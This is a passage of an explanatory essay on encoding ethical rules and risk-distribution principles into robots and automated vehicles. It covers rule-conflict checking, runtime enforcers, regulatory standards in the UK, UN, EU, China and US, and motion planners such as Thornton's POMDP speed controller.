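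The number of conflicts is also a poor measure of ethical disagreement. Getir Yaman and colleagues report that the conflicts in the dressing robot's rules came mainly from experts using different names for the same capability. The drone could do so little that the experts wrote similar rules for it, and many were redundant. Repairs cut the drone's rules from 17 to nine and the dressing robot's from 21 to 16. The researchers then checked each design against the rules that applied to it. The drone's design broke one of two rules by flying home with a low battery when it should have sounded an alarm to warn someone near a fire. The dressing robot's design broke one of five.

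The two tools have different strengths. Getir Yaman and colleagues' tool compares rules in pairs, which their experts found easier to follow, but some redundancies appear only when three or more rules are considered together. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, a robot must signal as soon as someone asks it to open the curtains, and must open them within 20 minutes of signalling. A third rule, that it must open them within 30 minutes of the request, is redundant given both of these rules but not given either one alone. Checking pairs can also be slow. When Getir Yaman and colleagues made every time limit in the dressing robot's rules eight times longer, the redundancy check on the full set did not finish in six hours.

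### Enforcing rules while the system runs

Even a design that passes these checks can meet situations that the model left out. De Sanctis and colleagues therefore run the rules in a separate program, called an enforcer, while the robot operates. The enforcer monitors the robot and its surroundings, determines which rules apply, and sends the required actions to the part of the robot that schedules tasks. These actions override whatever the robot had planned. The researchers tested the enforcer with nine rules for the rehabilitation robot, in simulation and on a real robot, and found that it kept to the rules and added negligible delay.

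Because the rules are separate from the rest of the software, a team can change them without rebuilding everything. If the law changed, for example, a car company could update its ambulance rule without retraining the planner.

An enforcer would be harder to use in a car than in De Sanctis and colleagues' robot, which can safely change what it is doing only when it is in a stable state. The robot can usually reach one by pausing between exercises, but a car may be halfway past a cyclist when the siren starts, and it can't simply stop what it is doing. The company would have to define when the enforcer may interrupt a manoeuvre and what the car does until then.

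The method also depends on a complete set of rules. De Sanctis and colleagues treat the robot's behaviour as ethical whenever no rule requires a correction, which assumes that the rules cover every relevant principle. They acknowledge that if the rules omit a principle, the robot may behave unacceptably with no rule to correct it.

### Consistent rules can still be wrong

Suppose the team adds a rule that the car must sound its horn within 2 seconds of coming up behind a cyclist. The rule would frighten cyclists, but it would pass those checks because it doesn't contradict R1 to R4 and isn't redundant. A checker can't detect that the rule is bad, because it uses only what people have written down.

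The method's supporters don't claim otherwise. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), which translates the rules into ordinary logic so that standard software can reason about them, says that an ethical review of the whole system is still essential. The checker would find the horn rule's fault if people listed "the car startles a cyclist who has done nothing wrong" as a concern, but somebody has to think of that concern first, which is a good reason to include cyclists in the process. Silva Junior and colleagues add that rules alone don't record what people wanted from them. Their normative goals would help, because a reviewer who knew that the horn rule was meant to reassure cyclists could see that it does the opposite.

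### Rules that depend on perception

A rule about a distressed pedestrian is useful only if the car can recognise distress. In the SLEEC language, the answer to whether someone is distressed is always available immediately, though Getir Yaman and colleagues accept that a system may have to infer it from the person's heart rate, facial expression and tone of voice. A care robot might get some of this from a patient's smartwatch, but a car's cameras capture a stranger's face from 30 metres away, perhaps in the rain. If the software fails to recognise the distress, the rule is never triggered, so the enforcer makes no correction.

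One way to handle uncertainty is to write it into the rules. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Toolkit for specification, validation and verification*, plan to let people specify different responses for different levels of certainty. For example, a car might stop if it was at least 80% sure that a pedestrian was distressed, and slow down if it was between 30% and 80% sure. Somebody would have to justify those thresholds, which would be useful only if the software's estimates were accurate.

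Another reply, from Calinescu and colleagues, is that if a rule needs an ability the system lacks, the team should add it, or stop the project if it can't. For a car, a better proxy may be enough. Software can probably detect that someone has stepped back from the kerb more reliably than it can detect fear, although the rule would then miss people who are frightened but stand still.

### When to stop adding exceptions

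Calinescu and colleagues cite Alan Turing's remark that nobody can write a set of rules for what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance. They concede that it is hard to say when a set of defeaters is sufficient. For example, AutoCar's rule-writers added 20 rules to the original 19 to fix the faults that the checker had found.

Getir Yaman and colleagues expect most systems to need tens of rules rather than hundreds, with few long chains of defeaters. That may be true of a dressing robot, but nuTonomy's developers expected a full rulebook for one place's traffic laws to need about 200 rules. These would form 19,900 possible pairs. Many pairs involve unrelated actions and need no check, but checking the rest would still take much more work than for the dressing robot, which had only 49 pairs to check.

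A more convincing reply is that a car's rules have to cover only its operational design domain, and that a team can add exceptions after the car is on the road. The car would still need a cautious default for situations nobody had foreseen, and the team would need a criterion for deciding when the rules were good enough for the car to be deployed. Calinescu and colleagues call for research on such criteria.

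Developers could stop looking for exceptions when a large batch of recorded drives produces no new ones. But if an exception comes up once in 2,000 encounters with cyclists, there is about a 60% chance that 1,000 recorded encounters won't include it.

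## Setting limits on risk and on who bears it

A rule that makes a car slow down when something blocks its view can pass every consistency check without specifying how slowly the car should go. Somebody still has to choose a number, or a benchmark such as how a good human driver would drive. That choice limits how much danger the car may create. It also affects who faces the danger, because a lower speed past a parked van protects anyone behind the van but delays the passengers.

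### How fast to pass a parked van

Return to the van that hides part of the kerb at the crossing, and suppose a person could first come into view $d$ metres ahead of the car. Solving the earlier stopping-distance formula for speed gives the highest speed from which the car can still stop:

$$v=a\left(\sqrt{t^2+\frac{2d}{a}}-t\right)$$

With a delay of 0.5 seconds before the brakes take hold ($t$) and braking at 5 metres per second squared ($a$), the car may travel at up to about 7.8 metres per second (17 mph) if $d$ is 10 metres, but only 5 metres per second (11 mph) if $d$ is 5 metres.

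These delay estimates assume that the car normally travels at 25 mph, slows for the van at 3 metres per second squared, holds the lower speed for 20 metres and then accelerates at 2 metres per second squared. Slowing enough to stop within 10 metres delays the passengers by about 1.2 seconds, and slowing enough to stop within 5 metres delays them by about 3.6. The lower speed adds 2.4 seconds but lets the car stop for someone who steps out 5 metres ahead. The faster car would travel 3.9 metres before its brakes took hold and would hit that person at about 7.1 metres per second (16 mph), only slightly below its speed before braking.

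The choice of $d$ depends on whom the engineers imagine behind the van. An adult who leans out to check for traffic comes into view early, while a running child or a wheelchair user behind the van's bonnet may appear only at the last moment. Engineers who choose 10 metres give those people less protection to save 2.4 seconds, even if they only meant to describe a typical pedestrian. The engineers also have to decide which road surfaces to plan for, because if wet leaves reduce the braking rate to 3 metres per second squared, a car doing 7.8 metres per second needs 14 metres to stop.

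If the company's records show that engineers chose 10 metres because 99% of the people they filmed came into view at least that far ahead, a reviewer can ask who the other 1% were. If most were children, the company might keep 10 metres on an industrial estate and use 5 metres near a school.

### The careful and competent driver

Authorities mostly compare the car with a human driver instead of setting such numbers. In January 2022, a joint report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission considered three standards. The car could be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded to the consultation wanted self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about the standard, and some thought all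 three were too low. The Scottish Law Commission also lists equity in the distribution of risk as an issue.

The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles, proposes the first version. It rules out comparing cars with an average that includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a manufacturer can't justify a poor system by saying that many people drive worse. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the standard was unambitious for a machine that never gets tired. The government replied that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that demanding one could delay cars that would make the roads safer.

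The benchmark doesn't determine how a careful and competent driver would pass the van. The call for evidence produced no clear definition, and participants in government workshops found the phrase somewhat ambiguous. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more specific version for automated lane-keeping systems, based on drivers good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a summary on a website that tracks vehicle regulation, proposed UN guidance would let manufacturers use a reference driver, a list of behaviours or both. They would have to explain how they apply the concept, but the guidance would not presume that any approach is better.

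A reference driver is a model of a human with, for example, a fixed reaction time. Suppose the model driver reacts in 1 second, brakes at 5 metres per second squared and passes the van at 7 metres per second (16 mph). This driver needs 11.9 metres to stop. A car that brakes equally hard but reacts in 0.2 seconds can stop in the same distance from almost 10 metres per second (22 mph). If it passes the van at that speed, its passengers get all the benefit of its quicker reactions. If it passes at 7 metres per second instead, it can stop in 6.3 metres, and the benefit goes to people at the kerb.

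The faster car is also less safe than the human in some respects. If someone steps out 5 metres ahead, the human hits them at 7 metres per second, before starting to brake. The car has time to brake but still hits them at about 8.3 metres per second because it was going faster. A manufacturer that reported only stopping distances could therefore claim to match the human while making some collisions worse. A list of behaviours that includes slowing down near a hidden kerb avoids this problem, but someone still has to set the speed.

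### When an average hides a group

Suppose that each year human drivers in a city injure 700 people in vehicles, 290 people on foot and 10 wheelchair users, and that automated cars would injure 400, 180 and 20 instead. Total injuries would fall by 40%, so a regulator who looked only at the total would approve the cars, even though injuries to wheelchair users would double.

Averaging over different places and types of vehicle can mislead as well. The European Union's type-approval rules, which a vehicle must meet before it can be sold, require documentation that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks and suggest a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. While the rules were in draft, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected to basing such limits on decades-old national data covering different kinds of vehicle. It gave the example of automated valet parking.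 Cars move slowly in car parks and kill few people per hour whoever is driving, so a parking system could be much more dangerous than human drivers there and still meet a limit based on ordinary roads. ETSC wanted limits to be based on recent data from the place and service in question, and to be stricter than current performance.

The British government considered but rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Early fleets will be too small to show reliably whether they have met such a target, and collisions are known only after the cars are on the road, too late to decide whether to authorise them. The local records available for comparison are also incomplete. These are good reasons not to make a collision rate the test for authorisation, but weaker reasons for having no numbers at all, because a tester can measure the speed at which a car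 passes a hidden kerb before anyone is hurt.

Checking many groups separately can produce false alarms. If a regulator compares 40 groups and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about two groups will appear worse off even if the cars are as safe for every group as human drivers are. The regulator should therefore name the groups in advance and give reasons for choosing them, such as a known weakness in detecting wheelchairs. For small groups, the regulator would also need evidence from staged tests, because injuries may be too rare to reveal a pattern for years.

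### The UN texts of June 2026

A UN forum on vehicle standards produced the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems, UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of two parallel texts with different legal effects. *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an article on the law firm blog Inside Global Tech, explains that one is a regulation that binds the countries applying it, which are expected to include EU members and Japan. The other is a global technical regulation, a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China.

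The template passed by consensus on 24 June 2026, with three abstentions, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The binding text will take effect as UN Regulation No. 185 at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months of the United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July.

Both texts use the competent and careful driver as a general standard. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, quotes several duties from the draft template. One is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". Another is that the car must aim to reduce the severity of any collision it can't avoid. The draft did not set quantitative performance requirements.

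Instead, a manufacturer must present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must also run a safety management system and monitor its cars on the road. A co-chair of the drafting group explained in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) that the rules rely on these requirements more than on strict pass/fail tests. For the parked van, the manufacturer would choose the 10 metres or the 5 and argue that the remaining risk was reasonable. The authority would then accept or reject the argument.

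This suits a technology that changes quickly and works in many different cities. However, two authorities could accept different distances, and a pedestrian might never learn which one applied. The duty to reduce severity also doesn't specify whose injuries count. A manoeuvre that saves two passengers from bruises but breaks a cyclist's leg could count as reducing severity or increasing it, depending on how the manufacturer adds up the injuries.

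In September 2026, soon after the vote, the UK pointed out in a paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) that some requirements in the binding regulation had no matching provisions for assessing them. Governments also haven't settled who counts as a road user. An expert from the group Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". The draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, but some experts asked whether the change would mean cars had to respond to insects. The experts postponed the question to a later meeting. A wider definition could require a car to accept some risk or delay for a dog's sake, not just to avoid injuring its passengers.

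### Britain's draft principles

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires Britain's transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles. The secretary must have "particular regard" to it when deciding whether a car can drive itself safely, and must report each year on how well the whole fleet is doing. The act aims for authorised cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for the roads to be safer with the cars than without them.

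The June 2026 draft contains ten principles. Most describe behaviour, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and driving predictably. The sixth is that self-driving vehicles should improve road safety for all, which includes "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The seventh is that cars should be considerate around people more at risk, including children, older adults and disabled people. The tenth requires any human data used for comparison to come from unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding drivers in similar places. That would prevent some of the misleading comparisons ETSC had in mind.

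The effect of the principle depends on how "disproportionate" is interpreted. In the city example, ten more wheelchair users are injured each year and 400 fewer people are injured overall. An increase of ten looks small compared with the total benefit, but it doubles wheelchair users' risk, which looks disproportionate. The government's explanation is stricter than the principle. In it, the government says that better road safety overall should not come at the expense of any group. If ministers mean that, they should remove the word "disproportionate" or state how large an increase they would accept.

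The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to the UK government's *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). Even once finalised, principles that a minister must have regard to would work more like terms in a cost function than constraints, because the minister could authorise a car that did slightly worse on one and much better on the others.

### China and the United States

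China announced its own standards on 4 August 2026, which take effect on 1 July 2027 and cover both robotaxis and cars that need a human ready to take over. According to The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles*, manufacturers must ensure that their systems can match the safety of human drivers and tell buyers about the systems' limitations. A Chinese representative had told the UN forum that the national rules would build on the UN draft but contain more detailed provisions. The strictness of the benchmark will depend on which human drivers the authorities use, because matching the average driver is much easier than matching a careful one.

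The United States voted for the UN template but doesn't have to adopt it. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that countries are expected to start incorporating the text into national law, or to notify the UN if they can't. Sidley thought the US would almost certainly not adopt the template. American law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so a general argument about reasonable risk fits poorly with that system.

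NHTSA is planning its own standard, based on "behavioral competencies", or driving skills that a car must demonstrate. The rule's entry on the Office of Management and Budget's website calls for tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable". The agency plans to choose metrics for predicting and tracking the safety outcomes linked to each skill. Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, hopes to finish before President Trump's current term ends, Amy Stillman reports in Bloomberg's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*. Morrison wants manufacturers to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle complies.

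The work is at an early stage. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), published on 31 July, announced only that work on performance requirements had begun. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes a three-year, $5 million partnership with a consortium linked to SAE International to support the standard. The agenda scheduled the first request for public comment in October, but Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), dated 19 November, describes new proposals on tyres and lighting without mentioning one on competencies. NHTSA is also collecting comments until July 2027 on voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on the same subject.

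A test for the parked van might have a dummy step out 10 metres ahead of the car. NHTSA would have to choose that distance in public, where pedestrians' groups could argue for 5 metres. Under the UN approach, the figure could remain in a manufacturer's safety case. If the test distance is fixed, however, a company could tune its cars to pass at exactly 10 metres and do no better at 9. Varying the distance from test to test and keeping the exact values secret would help, but would give manufacturers less of the certainty that Morrison promised them.

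In 2017 NHTSA dropped ethics from its guidance partly because there was no metric for it. A test with a pass mark would provide one for this situation. By setting the pass mark, the agency would be making an ethical decision about how much delay passengers must accept to protect someone they can't see, even if it didn't describe the decision that way.

### Rules for unavoidable harm

European authorities have been more explicit about collisions that a car can't avoid. In 2017, the German ethics commission prohibited distinguishing between possible victims by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It also prohibited offsetting one victim against another, but thought that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. It added that those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

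The ban on offsetting victims and the permission to reduce injuries seem to conflict. One way to reconcile them is by when the decision is made. A policy chosen before anyone knows who will be in danger can lower everybody's risk, whereas a car that picks out one person to hit in order to save two others sacrifices that person. But the car still has to apply the policy to particular people, and the distinction may make little difference to someone hit under a policy of hitting one person instead of two.

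German legislators adopted part of this in 2021, in a law on vehicles that drive themselves within approved areas. The law requires the accident-avoidance system to give human life the highest priority. If the system can't avoid endangering one life or another, it must not weigh the lives by personal characteristics. The law omits the commission's protection for uninvolved people, so it doesn't settle whether a car may swerve toward a bystander to spare two people in the road.

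The EU's type-approval rules, issued in 2022, contain the same ban on weighing people by personal characteristics. They also require that protecting people outside the vehicle not rank below protecting those inside it. This would rule out a setting that lets passengers make themselves safer by putting pedestrians at greater risk.

The ban is hard to apply because a car has good reasons to recognise children. They are more likely to run into the road, and under Britain's draft principles cars should take particular care around them. Using age to predict movement is compatible with the ban, but using it to estimate injuries may not be. An 80-year-old is more likely than a 30-year-old to die from the same impact, so a planner that includes this difference and minimises expected deaths will tend to steer toward the younger person, even though it counts every death equally.

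Engineers could turn the ban into a requirement such as "In a simulated unavoidable collision, the car's manoeuvre shall not change when testers replace one person with another of a different age or sex who stands and moves in the same way." Testers could check this even for a planner that had learned its behaviour. The requirement would also stop the car from giving frail people extra protection, which some may see as a drawback. Regulators should state whether they consider frailty a personal characteristic or a legitimate part of estimating harm.

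In 2020, an expert group advising the European Commission recommended that no category of road user should face more risk from automated cars than from human driving. Cars might have to behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists to give them the same protection as other road users. The group thought that nobody could regulate a car's exact behaviour in every unavoidable crash. It proposed judging that behaviour by whether it followed from a way of distributing risk throughout ordinary driving that aimed at safety and equality. The proposal leaves open which distribution is fair.

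### Three principles for distributing risk

Suppose the car is approaching the parked van while a cyclist comes the other way. The car can stay in its lane and slow gently, move out to get a better view of the kerb, or move out and slow sharply. Moving out brings it closer to the cyclist, and slowing sharply raises the chance that the driver behind will run into it. The table gives invented figures for each person's chance of serious injury per 10 million approaches.

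| Manoeuvre | Passenger | Person behind the van | Cyclist | Total | Highest | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 1 | 9 | 1 | 11 | 9 | 2 seconds |
| Move out | 2 | 6 | 6 | 14 | 6 | 1 second |
| Move out and slow | 4 | 4 | 5 | 13 | 5 | 4 seconds |

If the car minimises total risk, it stays in its lane. If the company caps each person's risk at 7 and lets the car choose the quickest permitted manoeuvre, it moves out. If the car gives priority to the worst off by making the highest individual risk as low as possible, it moves out and slows down. A planner could apply any of these principles to the same risk estimates.

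Minimising total risk leads to the fewest injuries. The same person may also be a passenger one day and a pedestrian the next, and someone who spent equal time in all three positions would be safest under this principle. But a person who never rides in such cars is never in the passenger's position, and here the person behind the van bears 9 of the 11 units of risk. The total also depends on the number of people. With four people behind the van instead of one, the totals become 38, 32 and 25, and under this principle the car should move out and slow down. The other two principles would give the same answers as before, because each person's risk is unchanged.

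A cap limits the risk to each person, and a regulator can write it into a requirement. Like any threshold, though, it may be arbitrary. A cap of 5 would require the car to move out and slow down, while a cap of 4 would leave it with no permitted manoeuvre. A cap of 7 would still let the car expose the cyclist to 6 units of risk instead of 1 to save a second. If the cap applies to each approach rather than each person, risk can also build up for people who cross often. Someone who crosses there four times a day, at a risk of 7 in 10 million each time, has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious injury every year. A cap on each person's annual risk would protect regular users better, but a single car can't track how often someone crosses, so the company would have to calculate that risk across its whole fleet.

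Giving priority to the worst off is the maximin rule applied to risks, and it has the same fault. It would rank a manoeuvre that exposed all three people to a risk of 4.9 above one that exposed them to risks of 5, 1 and 1. A milder version squares each risk before adding, so that large risks count for more without overriding everything else. The total is 72 for the first manoeuvre and 27 for the second, so the second ranks as better. In the table, moving out and slowing down still ranks as best. Squaring the risks instead of, say, cubing them needs a justification.

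None of these principles involves comparing the car with a human driver. Suppose a careful human passing the van would expose the passenger to a risk of 2, the person behind the van to 7 and the cyclist to 3, for a total of 12. Compared with that, staying in lane would lower the total risk but raise the risk to the person behind the van. Moving out would double the cyclist's risk, and moving out and slowing sharply would double the passenger's and also raise the cyclist's. A rule that no group may be worse off than with a careful human driver would therefore exclude all three, and the company would have to find another manoeuvre, such as slowing gently from further back.

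That rule seems the best place to start, because it prevents a company from using one group's gains to excuse another group's losses. It isn't enough on its own, since the human benchmark may already be unfair to pedestrians. Regulators could also cap annual risk for the most exposed groups, and require cars to minimise total risk within both limits. If no manoeuvre around a particular van met both limits, the car could approach more slowly or take another street, which would delay its passengers.

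## Building the requirements into the driving software

A company that limits its cars to 11 mph past a hidden kerb has to build that limit into the motion planner. Engineers can write the limit as a constraint, add a penalty for exceeding it, or train the planner until it slows down by itself. Their choice affects how strictly the car keeps to the limit and how easily an outsider can check that it does.

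### Duties as constraints, consequences as costs

Minimising a cost function resembles consequentialism because it compares actions by their results, while a constraint resembles a duty because no gain elsewhere can justify breaking it. In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, the Stanford engineers Gerdes and Thornton (2016) used this parallel to recommend constraints for avoiding collisions, and costs for smooth driving, mobility and traffic law. Giving a collision a million times the weight of a sharp turn would be a poor substitute for a constraint, because such lopsided weights can make the calculation unstable and produce extreme steering or braking. Virtue ethics could help engineers set the weights. For example, they might give passengers' comfort more weight in a taxi, as a good chauffeur would.

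Gerdes and Thornton ranked the constraints on collisions in the style of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics:

1. The car should not collide with a pedestrian or cyclist.
2. It should not collide with another vehicle, unless avoiding that would break the first rule.
3. It should not collide with anything else, unless avoiding that would break the first or second rule.

The rules refer to collisions because a car can't reliably predict injuries. Even if it could, it might make perverse choices. In an example from Goodall, a car that minimises harm hits a motorcyclist who is wearing a helmet instead of one who isn't, which gives riders a reason not to wear helmets.

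Their simulations of a blocked lane matched the earlier delivery van example. The car stayed behind the obstacle when both edges of its lane were hard constraints, and went round it when crossing the centre line carried a small penalty, as it might in a passing zone.

Gerdes and Thornton treated traffic laws as costs mainly because human drivers do. People roll through stop signs, drive slightly over the limit and cross double lines to pass parked vehicles. But it doesn't follow that a fleet of cars should do the same, and most respondents to the British bus survey opposed crossing double white lines to avoid holding up traffic.

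The software follows the ethical requirements least closely when the car can't satisfy every constraint. Engineers then commonly use soft constraints, which the planner may break for a very large penalty, with larger penalties for more important rules. If the penalties also grow with the size of the violation, a large violation of a less important rule can outweigh a small violation of a more important one. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 points per metre of intrusion into a pedestrian's safety margin and 100 points per metre into another vehicle's. Cutting 1 centimetre into the pedestrian's margin adds 10 points and cutting 20 centimetres into the vehicle's adds 20, so the planner moves closer to the pedestrian. nuTonomy's rulebooks avoid this because a more important rule always takes precedence, however small the violation.

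Costs and constraints also don't correspond neatly to moral theories. A cap on total expected injuries is a constraint, but it is meant to control consequences. Many duties depend on how harm comes about, such as whether the car shifted danger onto a bystander, and a constraint that only keeps the car away from obstacles ignores this. Such a constraint also covers only obstacles the car has detected, so it doesn't protect a pedestrian hidden behind a van.

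### Thornton's controller for a hidden pedestrian

In *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk*, Thornton (2018) tried to make a car slow down for a pedestrian it might not be able to see. In her simulation, a large stationary vehicle hides part of a crossing. One piece of software steers the car around the vehicle, and the new controller sets the car's speed using a partially observable Markov decision process, the type of model that Roff expected many planners to use.

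The controller's state consists of the car's speed, its distance along a 60-metre path, and whether a pedestrian is crossing. Speeds go up to 10 metres per second (22 mph) in steps of 1, and distances are in half-metre steps, which gives about 2,600 possible states. The controller has eleven actions, from 0% to 100% of the desired speed in steps of ten percentage points. Its two observations are how much of the area ahead is hidden and whether separate software has detected a pedestrian.

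After each action $a$ and observation $o$, the controller updates its belief about which state it is in:

$$b_{t+1}(s')\propto O(o\mid s')\sum_{s}T(s'\mid s,a)\,b_t(s)$$

Here $b_t(s)$ is the old probability of state $s$, $T$ is the chance of moving from $s$ to the new state $s'$, and $O$ is the chance of seeing $o$ in that new state. The symbol $\propto$ means the controller then scales the results to add up to 1.

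In an invented example, the controller starts with a 50% probability that someone is crossing. Its detector misses a hidden pedestrian 70% of the time and correctly finds nobody on an empty crossing 95% of the time. If the detector finds nobody, the probability falls only to 42%. After ten such readings it would be below 5%, even if a vehicle were still hiding the same part of the crossing. The formula treats the readings as independent, but the detector may be missing the same person for the same reason every time.

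The controller then chooses its actions based on three rewards:

- +100 for reaching the end of the path
- −50 for not yielding when a pedestrian is crossing
- −5 for driving faster than 6 metres per second (13 mph) when the car can't see a pedestrian crossing

These numbers are the controller's ethical specification, because they determine how much risk to a pedestrian the car will accept to make progress. For example, suppose waiting reduces the value of finishing from 100 to 90, and driving on incurs the 50-point penalty once if someone is crossing, which has probability $p$. Driving on is then worth $100-50p$, so the car drives on whenever $p$ is below 20%. With a penalty of 500, it would drive on only if $p$ were below 2%. A pedestrian might well object to the 20% threshold, which isn't visible in the list of rewards.

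The list of rewards also has no separate penalty for a collision, although Thornton describes the speeding penalty as orders of magnitude smaller than the one for a collision. A car that fails to yield gets the same penalty whether it misses the pedestrian by a metre or hits them. Harsh braking has no penalty either, though it affects the passengers and the driver behind.

Thornton compared the controller with a simpler one that slows the car in proportion to how much of the area ahead is hidden. When a pedestrian was hidden behind the vehicle, the simpler controller slowed the car, then sped it up again as it went round the vehicle, and the car narrowly missed the pedestrian. The simpler controller adjusted for the size of the hidden area but had no way to represent that someone might be there.

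The new controller avoided the near miss but got stuck behind the stationary vehicle. It slowed to about 2 metres per second (4 mph) as it approached, and because the steering software plans a shorter distance ahead at low speeds, it couldn't find a way round by the time it got close. Thornton ended the simulation after 12 seconds. When the pedestrian was in plain view, both controllers passed the vehicle and then stopped for the pedestrian, but the new one barely got round the vehicle.

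These were preliminary tests with two pedestrian positions, and Thornton concluded that the model of what the sensors observe needed improvement. The approximation she used to calculate the car's actions may also have contributed. It assumes the car will know the true state after its next step, so it gives no value to actions that help the car find out more. Thornton thought this was suitable because the actions weren't meant to gather information. But edging forward past a parked vehicle reveals more of the crossing, and a controller that gave value to this information might have favoured moving.

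### Later versions and a simpler alternative

Thornton's doctoral thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (2018), used value sensitive design to connect people's values to the specification of a controller for pedestrian crossings. It presents two iterations of the controller, both of which control the car's acceleration based on the estimated probability that a pedestrian is crossing. *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* (Thornton, Lewis and colleagues, 2018) describes the first, which dealt with a hidden crossing. Thornton tested the controllers on an experimental vehicle on a closed course.

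Kapania, Govindarajan and colleagues (2019) describe a version of Thornton's method in *A Hybrid Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles at Uncontrolled Intersections*, but don't say which iteration it comes from. Unlike in the early controller, the state includes the pedestrian's posture (distracted, walking or stopped), so the car can treat someone looking at a phone differently from someone waiting. It also includes the car's previous acceleration, which lets the controller penalise jerky driving. The reward is now the sum of separate terms for legality, safety, efficiency and smoothness. A reviewer can see which value each term serves, although someone still has to decide how to weight them.

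Kapania and colleagues' own controller has four modes instead of a reward function. The car drives normally until a pedestrian starts to cross. If it won't be well clear before the pedestrian reaches its lane, it brakes, gently when it has enough room and hard when it doesn't. If it is too close to stop, it speeds up to get out of the way. In 1,500 simulated approaches, half with each controller, both kept a safe distance from the pedestrian. But the simulated speed limit was only 4.5 metres per second (10 mph), so this was an easier test than a 25 mph road.

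One advantage of the four modes is that people can find the parts they object to. A pedestrian might be alarmed to learn that the car sometimes accelerates when someone steps out. Under the specification, the car also yields only once someone starts to cross, which puts the passengers' mobility ahead of the pedestrian's wish for an early sign. With a reward function, both behaviours could result from the weights without anyone having written them down.

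The choice of weights can greatly change the car's behaviour. *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions* (2019) combined a similar planner with automatic emergency braking and tested it on scenarios from Euro NCAP, the European car-safety programme. Depending on the settings, the car either passed obstacles cautiously and never needed emergency braking, or passed them faster and always needed it to avoid a collision. The study reports that choosing suitable reward values was difficult.

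### A planner that distributes risk

Thornton's early rewards represent the pedestrian's safety with a single penalty and leave out everyone else's safety. In 2023, Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp published a planner that estimates the risk to each road user separately. Geisslinger's 2024 dissertation at the Technical University of Munich, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, covers the same approach.

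For each possible path, the planner calculates

$$R_i=p_i\,H_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that person $i$ is in a collision and $H_i$ is the harm it would cause. On a scale where 1 is the worst harm, a 1% chance of a harm of 0.05 counts the same as a 0.1% chance of a harm of 0.5. Some people would rather face a likely bruise than an unlikely but serious injury, and this formula can't represent that preference.

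The planner combines five principles. It reduces total risk, gives priority to the worst off, treats people equally, considers who is responsible for the danger, and sets a maximum acceptable risk. The first four work mainly as cost terms, and the last is closer to a constraint. Geisslinger and his colleagues demonstrated the planner in selected scenes and then tested it in 2,000 simulated scenarios. Such tests can show how the planner shifts risk between people, but not whether the shift is fair.

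The earlier invented example of the parked van and the oncoming cyclist shows how sensitive the result can be. Staying in lane gave the three people risks of 1, 9 and 1, while moving out and slowing sharply gave them 4, 4 and 5. A simplified cost function might add the total risk, the highest individual risk and the differences between each pair of people:

| Manoeuvre | Total | Highest | Sum of differences | Cost if total counts 8 times | Cost if total counts 10 times |
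|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 11 | 9 | 16 | 113 | 135 |
| Move out and slow | 13 | 5 | 2 | 111 | 137 |

Raising the weight on total risk from 8 to 10 makes the car stay in its lane, which more than doubles the risk to the person behind the van. Putting a heavy weight on differences in risk would not be safe either, because a manoeuvre can reduce inequality by making the safer people worse off. For example, risks of 9, 9 and 9 are equal, but they leave two people worse off and nobody better off than risks of 1, 9 and 1.

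Kirchmair and Paulo criticised the planner on related grounds in 2023. According to Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, they objected that it was unclear how the principles had been selected, how the planner resolved conflicts between them, or how its decisions related to law and public expectations. Publishing the weights would answer only part of this objection, because it would show how the planner ranks two manoeuvres but not why that ranking is right.

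### Scores for each person's reasons

Engineers can check how well the car serves each person instead of combining everyone's interests into a single number. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, from Delft, adds such a check to an existing planner. The check scores the car's behaviour from 0 to 1 for a policymaker, a cyclist and the car's driver. If any score falls below 0.7, the planner searches for a new path.

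| Person | Reason | When the score falls below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Policymaker | Obeying the lane rules | The car crosses the centre line |
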